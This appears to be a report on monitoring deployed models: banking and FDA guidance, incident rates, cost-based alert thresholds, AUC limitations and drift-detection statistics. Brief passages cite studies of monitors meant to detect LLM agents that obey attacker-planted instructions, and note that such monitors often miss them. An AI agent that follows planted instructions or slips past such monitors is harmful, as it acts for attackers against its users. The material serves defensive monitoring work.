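US bank supervisors issued guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with two other federal agencies, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It distinguishes two ways of tracking a model in use. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what actually happened, such as predicted defaults with real ones.

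If a model's results stay outside the thresholds the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. How often the bank checks a model depends on the kind of model, its importance and when new data arrives. The agencies also want critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough influence to bring about changes. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

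The agencies set no performance thresholds of their own, so a supervisor learns little from the absence of a breach. Suppose two banks use the same lending model and 8% of borrowers default at each. If one bank sets its threshold at 7% and the other at 10%, only the first reports a breach. The supervisor needs to know each bank's default rate and why it chose its threshold.

The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and agents. If a large US bank had the same two systems as the hypothetical bank, the guidance would cover the lending model, but the bank would have to rely on its own risk management for the customer assistant. According to the consulting firm KPMG (2026), the agencies plan to request information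 on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### What the US medical-device regulator expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, is still working out what to ask of manufacturers once AI devices are on sale. In January 2025 it published draft guidance covering the devices' whole life. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes its advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes in performance. For testing before sale, the FDA recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups of patients as well as overall. The same breakdown would be useful for devices in use. The guidance is still a draft, but Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency listed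 finishing it among its top priorities for the next twelve months.

Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe future updates to its model when it applies for authorisation and later make them without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that manufacturers must carry out the updates exactly as planned, and advises linking each one to procedures for testing and monitoring. Because the manufacturer has stated beforehand what each update should do, the regulator can compare the results with the plan.

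The FDA has not settled on indicators for AI-enabled medical devices. In 2025 the agency consulted the public through *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*, asking about the basic contents of a monitoring plan: which metrics people use, over what period, from which data, and what prompts them to look more closely.

In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a specialist's commentary on the paper, lists three possible forms of monitoring: repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. The law firm Katten (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their own. A supplier's update to that model could change a device's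 behaviour even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has floated this idea before but has been reluctant to act on it. The agency stresses on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is for discussion only and does not address whether it has the legal powers it would need. The exchange would rely heavily on monitoring, and less than a year earlier the agency was still asking manufacturers how they do it.

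### Incidents and the amount of use

Suppose two providers of customer assistants report their incidents for a year to the same authority.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 4 |
| Uses | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 1.2 | 4.0 |

System B has 3.3 times as many incidents per use as System A, if both providers report equally well, but an official who saw only the first row would investigate System A. Officials also need the second row, the number of uses, to follow a single system over time. The bank's assistant handles 3.65 million conversations a year. If it causes 12 incidents in the first year and 18 in the next, while its use doubles, the count rises by half but the rate falls by a quarter, from 3.3 to 2.5 per million conversations.

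Providers often already have a figure for how much a system is used. AESIA's tables include predictions made, logins and interactions per user, any of which could serve as a measure of use if the provider kept the totals. But the sample incident report for the insulin pump gives the number of devices affected and not the number in service, so a regulator couldn't tell one faulty pump out of 50 from one out of 50,000.

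The comparison also depends on how many incidents each provider hears about:

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents reported

A provider that searches hard for problems can look more dangerous than one that does not. For example, System A may have a reported incident rate of 1.2 per million and System B a reported rate of 4 per million. If A's provider learns of only 30% of its incidents and B's provider learns of all of them, both systems have a true rate of 4 per million. If A's provider learns of less than 30%, System A has the higher true rate. To correct for this, an authority could ask how many cases each provider's reviewers read and what share of known errors the reviewers found when tested.

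With so few incidents, chance matters too. If the two systems were equally safe per use, System B would still account for at least four of the 16 incidents about one time in 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from about 0.8, which would make System B slightly safer, to about 11. That is a good reason to question B's provider, but weak evidence for taking the system off the market. A very small provider may report no incidents. After 100,000 uses without one, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million, so this doesn't show that its system is safer than A or B.

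The two systems may also be used for different tasks. Suppose that both have one incident per million uses on routine questions and five per million on payment instructions. If payment instructions make up 5% of A's uses and 75% of B's, the overall rates are 1.2 and 4.0 per million, although neither system is worse at either task. Authorities therefore need uses and incidents broken down by type of task.

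Providers must also agree on what counts as one use. If customers send an average of five messages per conversation, a provider that counts messages reports a rate one-fifth as high as a provider that counts conversations. The choice matters far more for the insulin pump. At 45 predictions a minute, one incident in 1,000 patient-years is about one in 24 billion predictions, which would make almost any device look safe. A rate per prediction would also make the broken pump in AESIA's example look safer, because it makes predictions 81 times as fast and so adds to the denominator 81 times as fast. Incidents per patient-year would avoid this, because the pump's prediction rate doesn't affect the denominator.

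## Setting a threshold from costs, rarity and staff time

A supervisor may ask why the bank raises an alert when 5% of applications lack an income figure, rather than 4% or 10%. The bank may have picked 5% because it is unusual compared with normal days or because it is the most the bank can accept, and these reasons lead to different thresholds.

### The unusual and the unacceptable

The 5% threshold identifies unusual readings. If 2% of applications normally have missing figures, chance alone typically moves that share by about 0.7 percentage points (its standard deviation) in an hour with 400 applications. A reading of 5% is more than four standard deviations above the baseline, so something has almost certainly changed. The calculation doesn't include how much harm the missing figures do.

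Suppose, by contrast, that the bank loses money on its loans once more than 7% of borrowers default within a year. Then 7% is the highest default rate the bank can accept, and it would need that limit even if 8% of borrowers had defaulted every year for a decade.

Alerts based on distance from a baseline suit indicators such as input drift, request volume and response time, where nobody knows which values are harmful. But they miss faults already present in the baseline, such as wrongful refusals of young applicants since the model's launch. In large samples, they also flag trivial changes. In a day of 10,000 applications, a rise in missing incomes from 2% to 2.5% is more than three standard deviations but affects only 50 more applicants. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) applies the same idea to hospitals, with alerts for treatment decisions that are unusual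 for a patient's condition. An unusual treatment may be right, so a clinician still has to judge it.

A fixed limit suits indicators with a known consequence, such as defaults, wrong interest rates or missed legal deadlines. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends a separate limit for each critical kind of error, because an average can hide a critical error. For example, invoice software that reads every description correctly but gets the amounts wrong may still score well overall.

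Many indicators need a warning level and an action level. The bank could set the warning level for defaults at 6%, which is unusual against its 5% baseline, and the action level at the 7% limit. At 6%, an engineer looks for the cause while lending continues. At 7%, the bank stops automatic approvals for the affected borrowers. Because defaults come to light late, the bank would apply both levels to the default rate it forecasts from early missed payments. The gap between the levels has to leave enough time to investigate.

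Levels can also sort individual cases. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) propose sorting payments into four bands, using a model's score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious each one is. Below 0.10, nobody acts. From 0.10 an analyst makes a quick check, from 0.60 the analyst opens a full case, and from 0.95 the case goes straight to a decision on whether to report it. They expect about 20, 3 and 0.5 alerts per 10,000 transactions in the upper three bands, but describe the cut-offs as illustrative.

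### The cost rule

For a single case, the bank can derive the threshold from two costs. Suppose that reviewing a loan application takes 15 minutes and costs €10, and that a serious error costs €1,000 if nobody catches it. If the probability of an error is p, skipping the review costs p × €1,000 on average. The review is worthwhile when this exceeds €10:

review if p > cost of a review ÷ loss that the review averts

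Here the threshold is €10 ÷ €1,000, or 1%. At exactly 1%, the bank spends €1,000 on 100 reviews to prevent one €1,000 loss, so it breaks even although 99 of the reviews find nothing.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with security alerts, puts the rule in another form:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The two forms agree if a miss costs the €990 that a review would have saved, since 10 ÷ (10 + 990) is also 1%. Under the second form, the common default of 0.5 is right only when a miss and a false alarm cost the same. A low threshold makes sense when acting on a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss. *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) describes a warning system for overloaded data centres, where a false alarm means pausing background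 jobs and a miss can mean an outage. The system uses a threshold of 0.1, which gives 91% recall and 53% precision.

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every error. If loan officers catch only 25% of the errors they review, as in one of the bank's two test results, reviewing a wrong decision averts €250 on average and the threshold rises to 4%. Lonkar instead adds to the threshold the probability that an error remains after review. If 2% of reviewed cases still contain an error, the threshold rises from 1% to 3%.

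It also assumes that p is a calibrated probability, which a monitor's score usually isn't. A score of 0.7 might correspond to a 2% chance of an error. To estimate the real chance, the bank can have people check random cases from each range of scores, although this is slow when errors are rare. Borrowing a cut-off from elsewhere is risky. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that look for faults in software-build files. Tuning the thresholds raised one model's F1 score from 79.7% to 85.4%, but thresholds tuned on that collection of files lowered the scores on a different collection.

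The loss from an error is the hardest number to estimate. It varies between cases, so a 1% chance of an error in a €50,000 loan may deserve a review before a 10% chance in a €500 loan. It also depends on whose loss the bank counts. A wrongly refused applicant may lose far more than the bank does, and if the bank counts only its own loss, it will set the threshold too high.

### Three settings for one monitor

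The bank's lending monitor flags 90% of serious errors and 1% of other cases. The table compares this setting with two stricter ones, for 10,000 applications and 10 serious errors a day. The last three rows show the combined cost of reviews and missed errors, assuming that reviewers recognise every error they see.

| | Sensitive | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
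| Recall | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Alerts a day | 109 | 37 | 16 |
| Serious errors caught a day | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Precision | 8% | 20% | 38% |
| Hours of review a day | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| Daily cost if a missed error costs €1,000 | €2,089 | €2,875 | €4,160 |
| Daily cost if a missed error costs €300 | €1,389 | €1,125 | €1,360 |
| Daily cost if a missed error costs €100 | €1,189 | €625 | €560 |

Each setting is cheapest at one of the three losses. Moving from strict to middle adds about 21 alerts and catches 1.5 more errors, or 14 alerts per extra error caught. Moving from middle to sensitive adds 71 alerts and catches another 1.5 errors, or 48 alerts per extra error caught. The strict setting is therefore cheapest when a missed error costs as much as about 3 to 14 reviews, the middle one between 14 and 48, and the sensitive one above 48. Below about three reviews, the bank saves money by not reviewing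 at all.

Overall precision is a poor guide to whether to lower a threshold because it averages over all alerts, while the cost rule applies to the alerts the change adds. The sensitive setting has a precision of 8%, but the 71 alerts it adds have a precision of only 2%. At a loss of €1,000, they are still worth reviewing because 2% is above the break-even precision of 1%.

The best setting also depends on how rare errors are. If engineers improved the lending model so that it made one serious error a day, the strict setting would become the cheapest even at a loss of €1,000 per missed error, costing €506 a day against €558 and €1,109 for the other two. If a faulty update made errors ten times as common, the sensitive setting would need only about six extra alerts for each extra error it caught. The probability threshold stays at 1% in both cases, but the score that corresponds to 1% changes,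 so the bank should recalibrate the monitor after a major change to the lending model.

### The budget rule

The cost rule does not account for whether staff have time for the reviews, or for reviewers becoming less reliable when overloaded. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a test with 125 actions by AI agents in which a miss counted 50 times as much as a false alarm. Under the rule, the best policy was to send every action to a person.

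Under the budget rule, the bank ranks cases by score and flags as many as its staff can examine. One reviewer working eight hours can handle 32 cases a day. Flagging that many falls between the strict and middle settings and would catch about seven of the ten errors. If the bank kept the sensitive setting and the reviewer took the 109 alerts in order of arrival, the reviewer would reach 32 and catch between two and three errors.

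*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses the same reasoning to set a limit on false alarms, since nearly all flagged cases are harmless when misuse is rare. It notes that some monitors have no workable threshold within a given budget. If the bank's monitor gave its top score to 100 harmless applications a day, no threshold could bring the list down to 32, and staff would have to pick among the ties at random.

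Alerts arrive through the day, so the bank can't wait until evening to rank them. It has to set the cut-off using earlier scores, so the number of alerts may differ from the plan. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) sets thresholds this way for warnings about financial securities and cautions that the number of false alerts may not match the target.

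Even when staff have time to spare, the bank should stop at the 1% threshold, because reviews below it cost more than they save. When staff time runs out first, the probability at the cut-off can be used to estimate the value of adding staff. A second reviewer at the bank would catch nearly one more error a day, averting about €940 in losses for €320 of work. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the best achievable result for each possible review budget, so that managers can see how much extra capacity would improve results.

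*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when reviewers work only on alerts, the best policy is to flag just enough cases to fill their time. When other requests compete with alerts for staff time, flagging more cases than that can be better. Suppose 100 people have needs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ten places go to random applicants. Each person has a 10% chance of applying unprompted and a 60% chance if flagged. Unprompted applicants already fill the places, so a rule that only fills capacity would flag nobody, and the average need of those served would be 0.5. Flagging the neediest 30% raises that average to 0.71. The bank would face this problem if its reviewers also handled complaints in order of arrival, but the problem would be much smaller if they always took the highest-scoring case first.

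Chan and colleagues then simulated alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using records from eight hospitals. Thresholds that ignored staff time achieved up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. The size of this gap depends on the assumed chances that staff check a patient with and without an alert, which a clinician estimated.

### Why a summary score does not choose a threshold

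Vendors and researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC gives weight to thresholds that flag half of all cases, which the bank would never use.

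Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity, the visible text, or both. In four settings, Gao set thresholds on one set of harmless cases, aiming to keep false alarms below 5% and below 10%, and then applied them to separate test cases. The table gives the results for the monitors that used both internal activity and text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Detected at the 5% limit | Detected at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
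|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request has high stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| An agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| An agent will fail a browser task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors have excellent scores but still miss 22% to 36% of their targets. For planted instructions, another version of the monitor reached an AUC of 0.92 when Gao scored each attempt separately, but it detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit.

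The browser monitor has no thresholds because Gao had only 23 harmless cases for setting them. Engineers need at least 59 harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%, by the same reasoning as for samples in which reviewers find no errors. With the same confidence, the bank would need 299 to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. These are the minimums for setting a threshold, and meeting them doesn't ensure that the threshold catches anything harmful.

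Even with enough cases to set the threshold, false alarms can exceed the limit. The monitor for planted instructions had 100 harmless cases for setting its threshold and a false alarm limit of 10%, but its rate reached 20%. The version that read only internal activity had a similar excess. Gao attributes that excess to a difference between the calibration and test cases, because chance would produce it less than once in 500 tries. In another experiment, retraining the refusal monitor for low false alarm rates reduced its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected more and raised fewer false alarms. At the 5% limit, a similar attempt made detection worse.

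Gao's study did not measure what a review costs, so it cannot show which threshold would have been worth using. The test with planted instructions covered one type of attack on one small model, had two fewer harmful cases than planned, and counted a false alarm if any of ten attempts at a task triggered one. The study shows that a high AUC can go with weak detection, but not how often this happens.

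Choosing the model with the highest AUC can also be a mistake. In the sepsis simulation, a model with an AUC of 0.806 led to up to 22.8% more timely treatment than one with an AUC of 0.826 when staff could check only 10 to 30 of 200 patients. The model with the lower AUC was better at ranking the patients near the top of the list.

AUC also doesn't account for how rare problems are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for each true one. If half were attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 80%. Precision at the 2% rate also ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%,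 depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, suggests that a team can compare models better by applying its own decision rule to held-out cases, counting the outcomes, and weighting them by its own base rate and costs.

### What a precision floor costs

Some organisations set a minimum precision, such as 90%, and accept whatever recall remains. Nahimana and Gaba tried this on 9.5 million artificial payments, of which about one in 1,000 was money laundering. They set the threshold on an earlier period and tested it on 1.43 million later payments, including 1,697 cases of laundering. They also defined an alert-budget rule, which caps the alerts per 10,000 payments and picks the threshold with the highest recall within that cap. For their best single model, the results closest to this rule are for reviewing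 the top 1% and top 5% of scores, or 100 and 500 alerts per 10,000 payments.

| Rule | Alerts | Laundering found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of at least 90% in the earlier period | 72 | 64 | 3.8% | 89% |
| Top 1% of scores | 14,257 | about 236 | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Top 5% of scores | 71,284 | about 580 | 34.2% | 0.8% |
| Fixed rules on amount and location, without a model | 152,464 | 525 | 31% | 0.3% |

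With the precision floor, analysts would rarely waste time, but 1,633 of the 1,697 cases would be missed. Moving to the top 1% adds about 82 alerts for each extra case found, or 27 hours of work at the 20 minutes per alert that Nahimana and Gaba assume. The top 1% is the better choice if a missed case costs more than 27 hours of an analyst's time and there are enough staff to review the alerts. That review would take about 4,750 hours in all, compared with 24 for the floor. A budget between the two may well be better than either, but the paper doesn't report results for any with this model.

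Nahimana and Gaba defend the floor by arguing that analysts can examine only a small fraction of payments. They expect tips, other institutions and audits to uncover what analysts miss. Their data are artificial and the figures come from a single run, so recall on real payments could be quite different.

A precision floor makes more sense when the alert itself does harm, for example by freezing a customer's account. The bank can instead include that harm in the cost rule. If each false alarm does €200 of harm to the customer on top of the €10 review, and a miss still costs €990, the threshold rises from 1% to 210 ÷ (210 + 990), or 17.5%. Unlike a floor of 90%, this figure comes from costs that other people can check and dispute.

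### One threshold or several

A single threshold can produce a higher false alarm rate for some groups than for others. Suppose the bank uses the middle setting, and 1,000 of its 10,000 daily applicants have a credit history from abroad. The monitor flags 1.2% of harmless applications from this group and 0.2% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.3%, but a tenth of the applicants get 12 of the 30 daily false alarms, each of which delays a loan. In Gao's test with planted instructions, one text-based monitor had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a messaging service. That was only two false alarms, too few to estimate the gap reliably.

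The bank should first check whether the same score carries the same chance of error in both groups. If a score of 0.7 carries a 2% chance of error for most applicants but 0.5% for those with a foreign credit history, a single cut-off applies the cost rule unequally. Setting each group's cut-off at the score where its chance of error reaches 1% would correct this.

If the scores are calibrated in both groups and false alarm rates still differ, the cost rule gives no reason for separate thresholds. The bank could raise the threshold for applicants with foreign credit histories until their false alarm rate matches that of other applicants, but reviewers would then miss more of the real errors in their applications. Better data on foreign credit records would reduce both false alarms and missed errors.

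To set separate thresholds, the bank would also need 998 harmless applications from each group to certify a false alarm rate of 0.3%. If a group is defined by a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, treating its members differently may be unlawful, so the bank would need legal advice first.

### Who should own the choice

Engineers can show what each threshold would catch and how many alerts it would raise, but they don't bear the losses from a missed error or manage the reviewers' time. A duty manager knows the workload but has a reason to raise the threshold in a busy week. Lonkar has the workflow owner set the limits before seeing any test results, with business, control and risk staff helping to estimate the losses. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system doesn't qualify to run without review, and nobody should relax a limit to make it pass.

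At the bank, the head of lending would be responsible for the threshold, and the risk department would check the estimated losses, including those to customers. The bank should record the two costs, the assumed base rate, the available staff hours and the date. The head of lending can then recalculate the threshold when the costs, base rate or staff hours change, and anyone who later sees alerts fall by half can check whether errors became rarer or someone changed the threshold.

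## Repeated checks and the false alarms they produce

A false alarm rate that looks harmless for one check adds up when software repeats the check every day on many indicators. Suppose the bank's lending model has 14 inputs, and the engineers test each of them for drift once a day. They raise an alert when the p-value falls below 5%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. On a day without drift, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the 14 tests produce 0.7 false alarms on average. If the inputs vary independently, the chance of at least one is

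1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

That makes 21 false alarms over 30 days, falling on about 15 of those days. Hourly tests would produce 17 a day. Related inputs, such as income and the amount requested, tend to cross the threshold together, so the false alarms fall on fewer days, but their average number stays the same.

False alarms still accumulate with only one test a day, but more slowly. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a practitioner who checks a model's calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. The expected number is 18, and the chance of a year without any is about one in 135 million.

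### The "cry wolf" experiment

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted such false alarms for five common detectors, using about 30,000 records with 14 features from a public dataset on adults' incomes. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data that served as the baseline, so there was no drift to find. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh ran each setting five times with different random draws.

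The detectors included the population stability index (PSI), with ten bands and the usual threshold of 0.2, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. Maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference compare all the features at once, also at the 5% level. For adversarial validation, Singh trained a classifier to tell the day's batch from the baseline and counted an alarm if its AUC reached 0.6. The table gives the average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

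| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

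A detector that raises few false alarms is of little use if it misses real drift. Using 200 records a day, Singh therefore raised the ages in the data gradually over ten days and recorded how often each detector flagged the change.

| Detector | Days with an alarm, ages up 5 years | Days with an alarm, ages up 20 years | Days to first alarm, ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
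| Population stability index | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| Least-squares density difference | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0% | 0% | Never |

Maximum mean discrepancy had some of the lowest false alarm counts but detected no drift. Singh attributes this to its default settings, which are poorly suited to detecting drift in a single feature.

The results for the three statistical tests should be treated with caution. Singh also ran the tests at a stricter significance level to correct for testing 14 features, but gives that level as 0.007, when 0.05 ÷ 14 is about 0.0036. Singh describes a substantial drop in false alarms after this correction, but the false alarm counts are identical with and without it for all three tests at all ten batch sizes. Singh reports no detection rates for the corrected tests, so the experiment doesn't measure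 how much the correction reduces sensitivity.

The uncorrected counts are also too low. At a 5% level, one test a day should give a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests a day should give one on about 15. The three tests averaged about 0.25 days with false alarms, close to the 0.2 expected from one test a day at a level of 0.007, so the stricter level may have been applied throughout. The PSI results don't have this problem, because that detector used a fixed threshold and no p-value.

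### Noise in the stability index

The PSI is never negative, so chance differences between two samples always push it up. For small differences, each band adds roughly the squared difference in shares divided by the baseline share. In a batch of N cases, chance produces an average squared difference of share × (1 − share) ÷ N, so each band adds about (1 − share) ÷ N. Summing over all the bands gives (bands − 1) ÷ N. A baseline of M cases contributes noise in the same way:

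average PSI without drift ≈ (bands − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

With ten bands, 50 cases and a baseline of 30,000, the formula gives an average index of 0.18 without drift, just under the threshold of 0.2. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, compared the formula with 10,000 simulated pairs of samples. The average index was 0.0183, and the theoretical value was 0.0180. They report 500 cases per sample, for which the formula predicts 0.036, but both of their figures fit samples of 1,000. Without drift, the index follows (1/N + 1/M) times a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. We can use this distribution to check how many of Singh's false alarms come from ordinary noise, assuming that one feature above 0.2 was enough for an alarm.

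| Records a day | Average PSI from noise | Chance that one feature passes 0.2 | Predicted days with an alarm | Reported days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 35% | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 1.8% | 7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.05% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.001% | Under 0.01 | 1.6 |

The formula explains the result at 50 records, but only a quarter of the false alarms at 100 and almost none at 150 and 200. The paper doesn't specify whether Singh required more than one drifting feature for an alarm. If so, the formula explains even less.

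Rare values are a likely cause of false alarms. A feature such as country of birth can't be divided into ten equal bands if most people share the same value, so some bands hold very few cases. If a band holds 2% of the baseline, a batch of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no cases from that band. The logarithm in the population stability index is undefined for an empty band, so software often replaces the zero with a tiny share such as 0.01%. At 0.01%, a band like this adds 0.105 to the index, and two are enough to pass an alert threshold of 0.2. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise against relying on the formula when a band is empty or has fewer than five expected cases, or when either sample has fewer than 400 cases.

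The bank can avoid the formula by simulating the noise, using the method in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The engineers draw thousands of artificial batches of the current size from the baseline shares, calculate the index for each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. The simulation then accounts for rare bands and the software's treatment of zeros. For ten equal bands and a baseline of 30,000, this threshold would be about 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.085 for 200, so a fixed threshold of 0.2 is too low for the smaller batch and too high for the larger one.

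### Real differences that don't matter

Large samples cause the opposite fault. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves, is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

1.36 × √(1/N + 1/M)

With 10,000 cases in each sample, as when the bank compares one day with another, this threshold is 0.019. An alert would go out if the share of applicants earning less than €30,000 rose from 40% to 42%. The difference is probably real, but it may have no effect on the quality of the lending decisions. The equivalent threshold for the PSI with ten bands is 0.0034, about a sixtieth of the usual 0.2.

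Du Pisanie and colleagues give an extreme example in which the share of men among a bank's customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. In a sample of 100,000, and with the baseline share treated as exact, the p-value is 0.15%. They recommend measuring the size of the change in a way that doesn't depend on the number of cases:

effect size for one band = |current share − baseline share| ÷ √(baseline share × (1 − baseline share))

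Here it is 0.01 for both men and women. They average the bands, weighted by their baseline shares, and treat a result above 0.1 as large enough to matter. The average is 0.15 for the fall in applicants' incomes that gave the bank a PSI of 0.135, so the change is significant in practice by this rule but minor by the PSI's rule of thumb.

Both cut-offs are conventions that take no account of losses. The bank can raise an alert only when a change has a p-value below a set threshold, to rule out noise, and is large enough to matter. Engineers set the minimum size by testing how much a change of that size affects decisions.

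### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy for many tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by their number:

level for each test = 0.05 ÷ 14 = 0.36%

Testing each of 14 inputs at the 0.36% level (5% divided by 14) keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day at or below 5%, whether or not the inputs are related. It also slows detection. If drift shifts one input's daily reading by one standard deviation, a test at the 5% level takes about six days on average to detect it, while a test at the 0.36% level takes about 36.

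The correction accounts for running 14 tests in one day, but not for repeating them every day, so the bank would still have a false alarm about every 20 days. To have only one a year, it would also have to correct for the number of days, which would lower the significance level for each test to 0.02%. The same drift would then go unnoticed for about ten months.

When several inputs drift at once, the bank can use a less strict rule that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. The engineers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and look for the last one that satisfies

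p-value in position k ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the inputs' p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of inputs. It finds the last input whose p-value is at or below its limit, then flags that input and all those before it. Suppose a team tests 14 inputs, and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.013, while the other ten are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags all four inputs. The Bonferroni correction, which uses the limit 0.0036 for every input, would flag only the first.

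The Benjamini–Hochberg rule's gain over Bonferroni depends on how many inputs drift. If only one drifts, the delay is nearly the same with both, about 36 days in the example. If all 14 independently drift by one standard deviation, Bonferroni flags at least one after about three days, while Benjamini–Hochberg takes no longer and usually flags more inputs. On days without any drift, every flag is false, and the chance of raising at least one is again 5%. The rule's basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

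### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have used control charts for repeated checks for a century. Engineers plot each reading and raise an alarm when it falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline average. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, chance alone triggers an alarm in 0.27% of checks, or one in 370. A single daily check would produce about one false alarm a year, but 14 charts with hourly readings would produce 0.9 a day.

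A control chart ignores the previous readings, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum adds the deviations up. The engineers first convert each reading to y, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations, and then calculate

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + y − 0.5)

Operators raise an alarm when the running sum of y − 0.5 passes 5, where y is how far a reading is above its normal average, in standard deviations. They keep a second sum to detect falls. Normal readings have an average y of zero, so subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum back towards zero. If the readings rise by one standard deviation, each adds 0.5 on average, and the sum reaches 5 after about ten checks.

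Another method, the exponentially weighted moving average, also uses past readings but gives more weight to recent ones:

new average = 0.2 × reading + 0.8 × old average

Averaging removes some of the noise, so the limits for this average are narrower than those for single readings. The table compares the methods for one indicator. The chart figures are all averages from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

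| Method | Checks between false alarms | Checks to notice a shift of one standard deviation | Checks to notice a shift of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 5% | 20 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Test at 0.36% | 280 | 36 | 1.9 |
| Three-sigma control chart | 370 | 43.9 | 2.0 |
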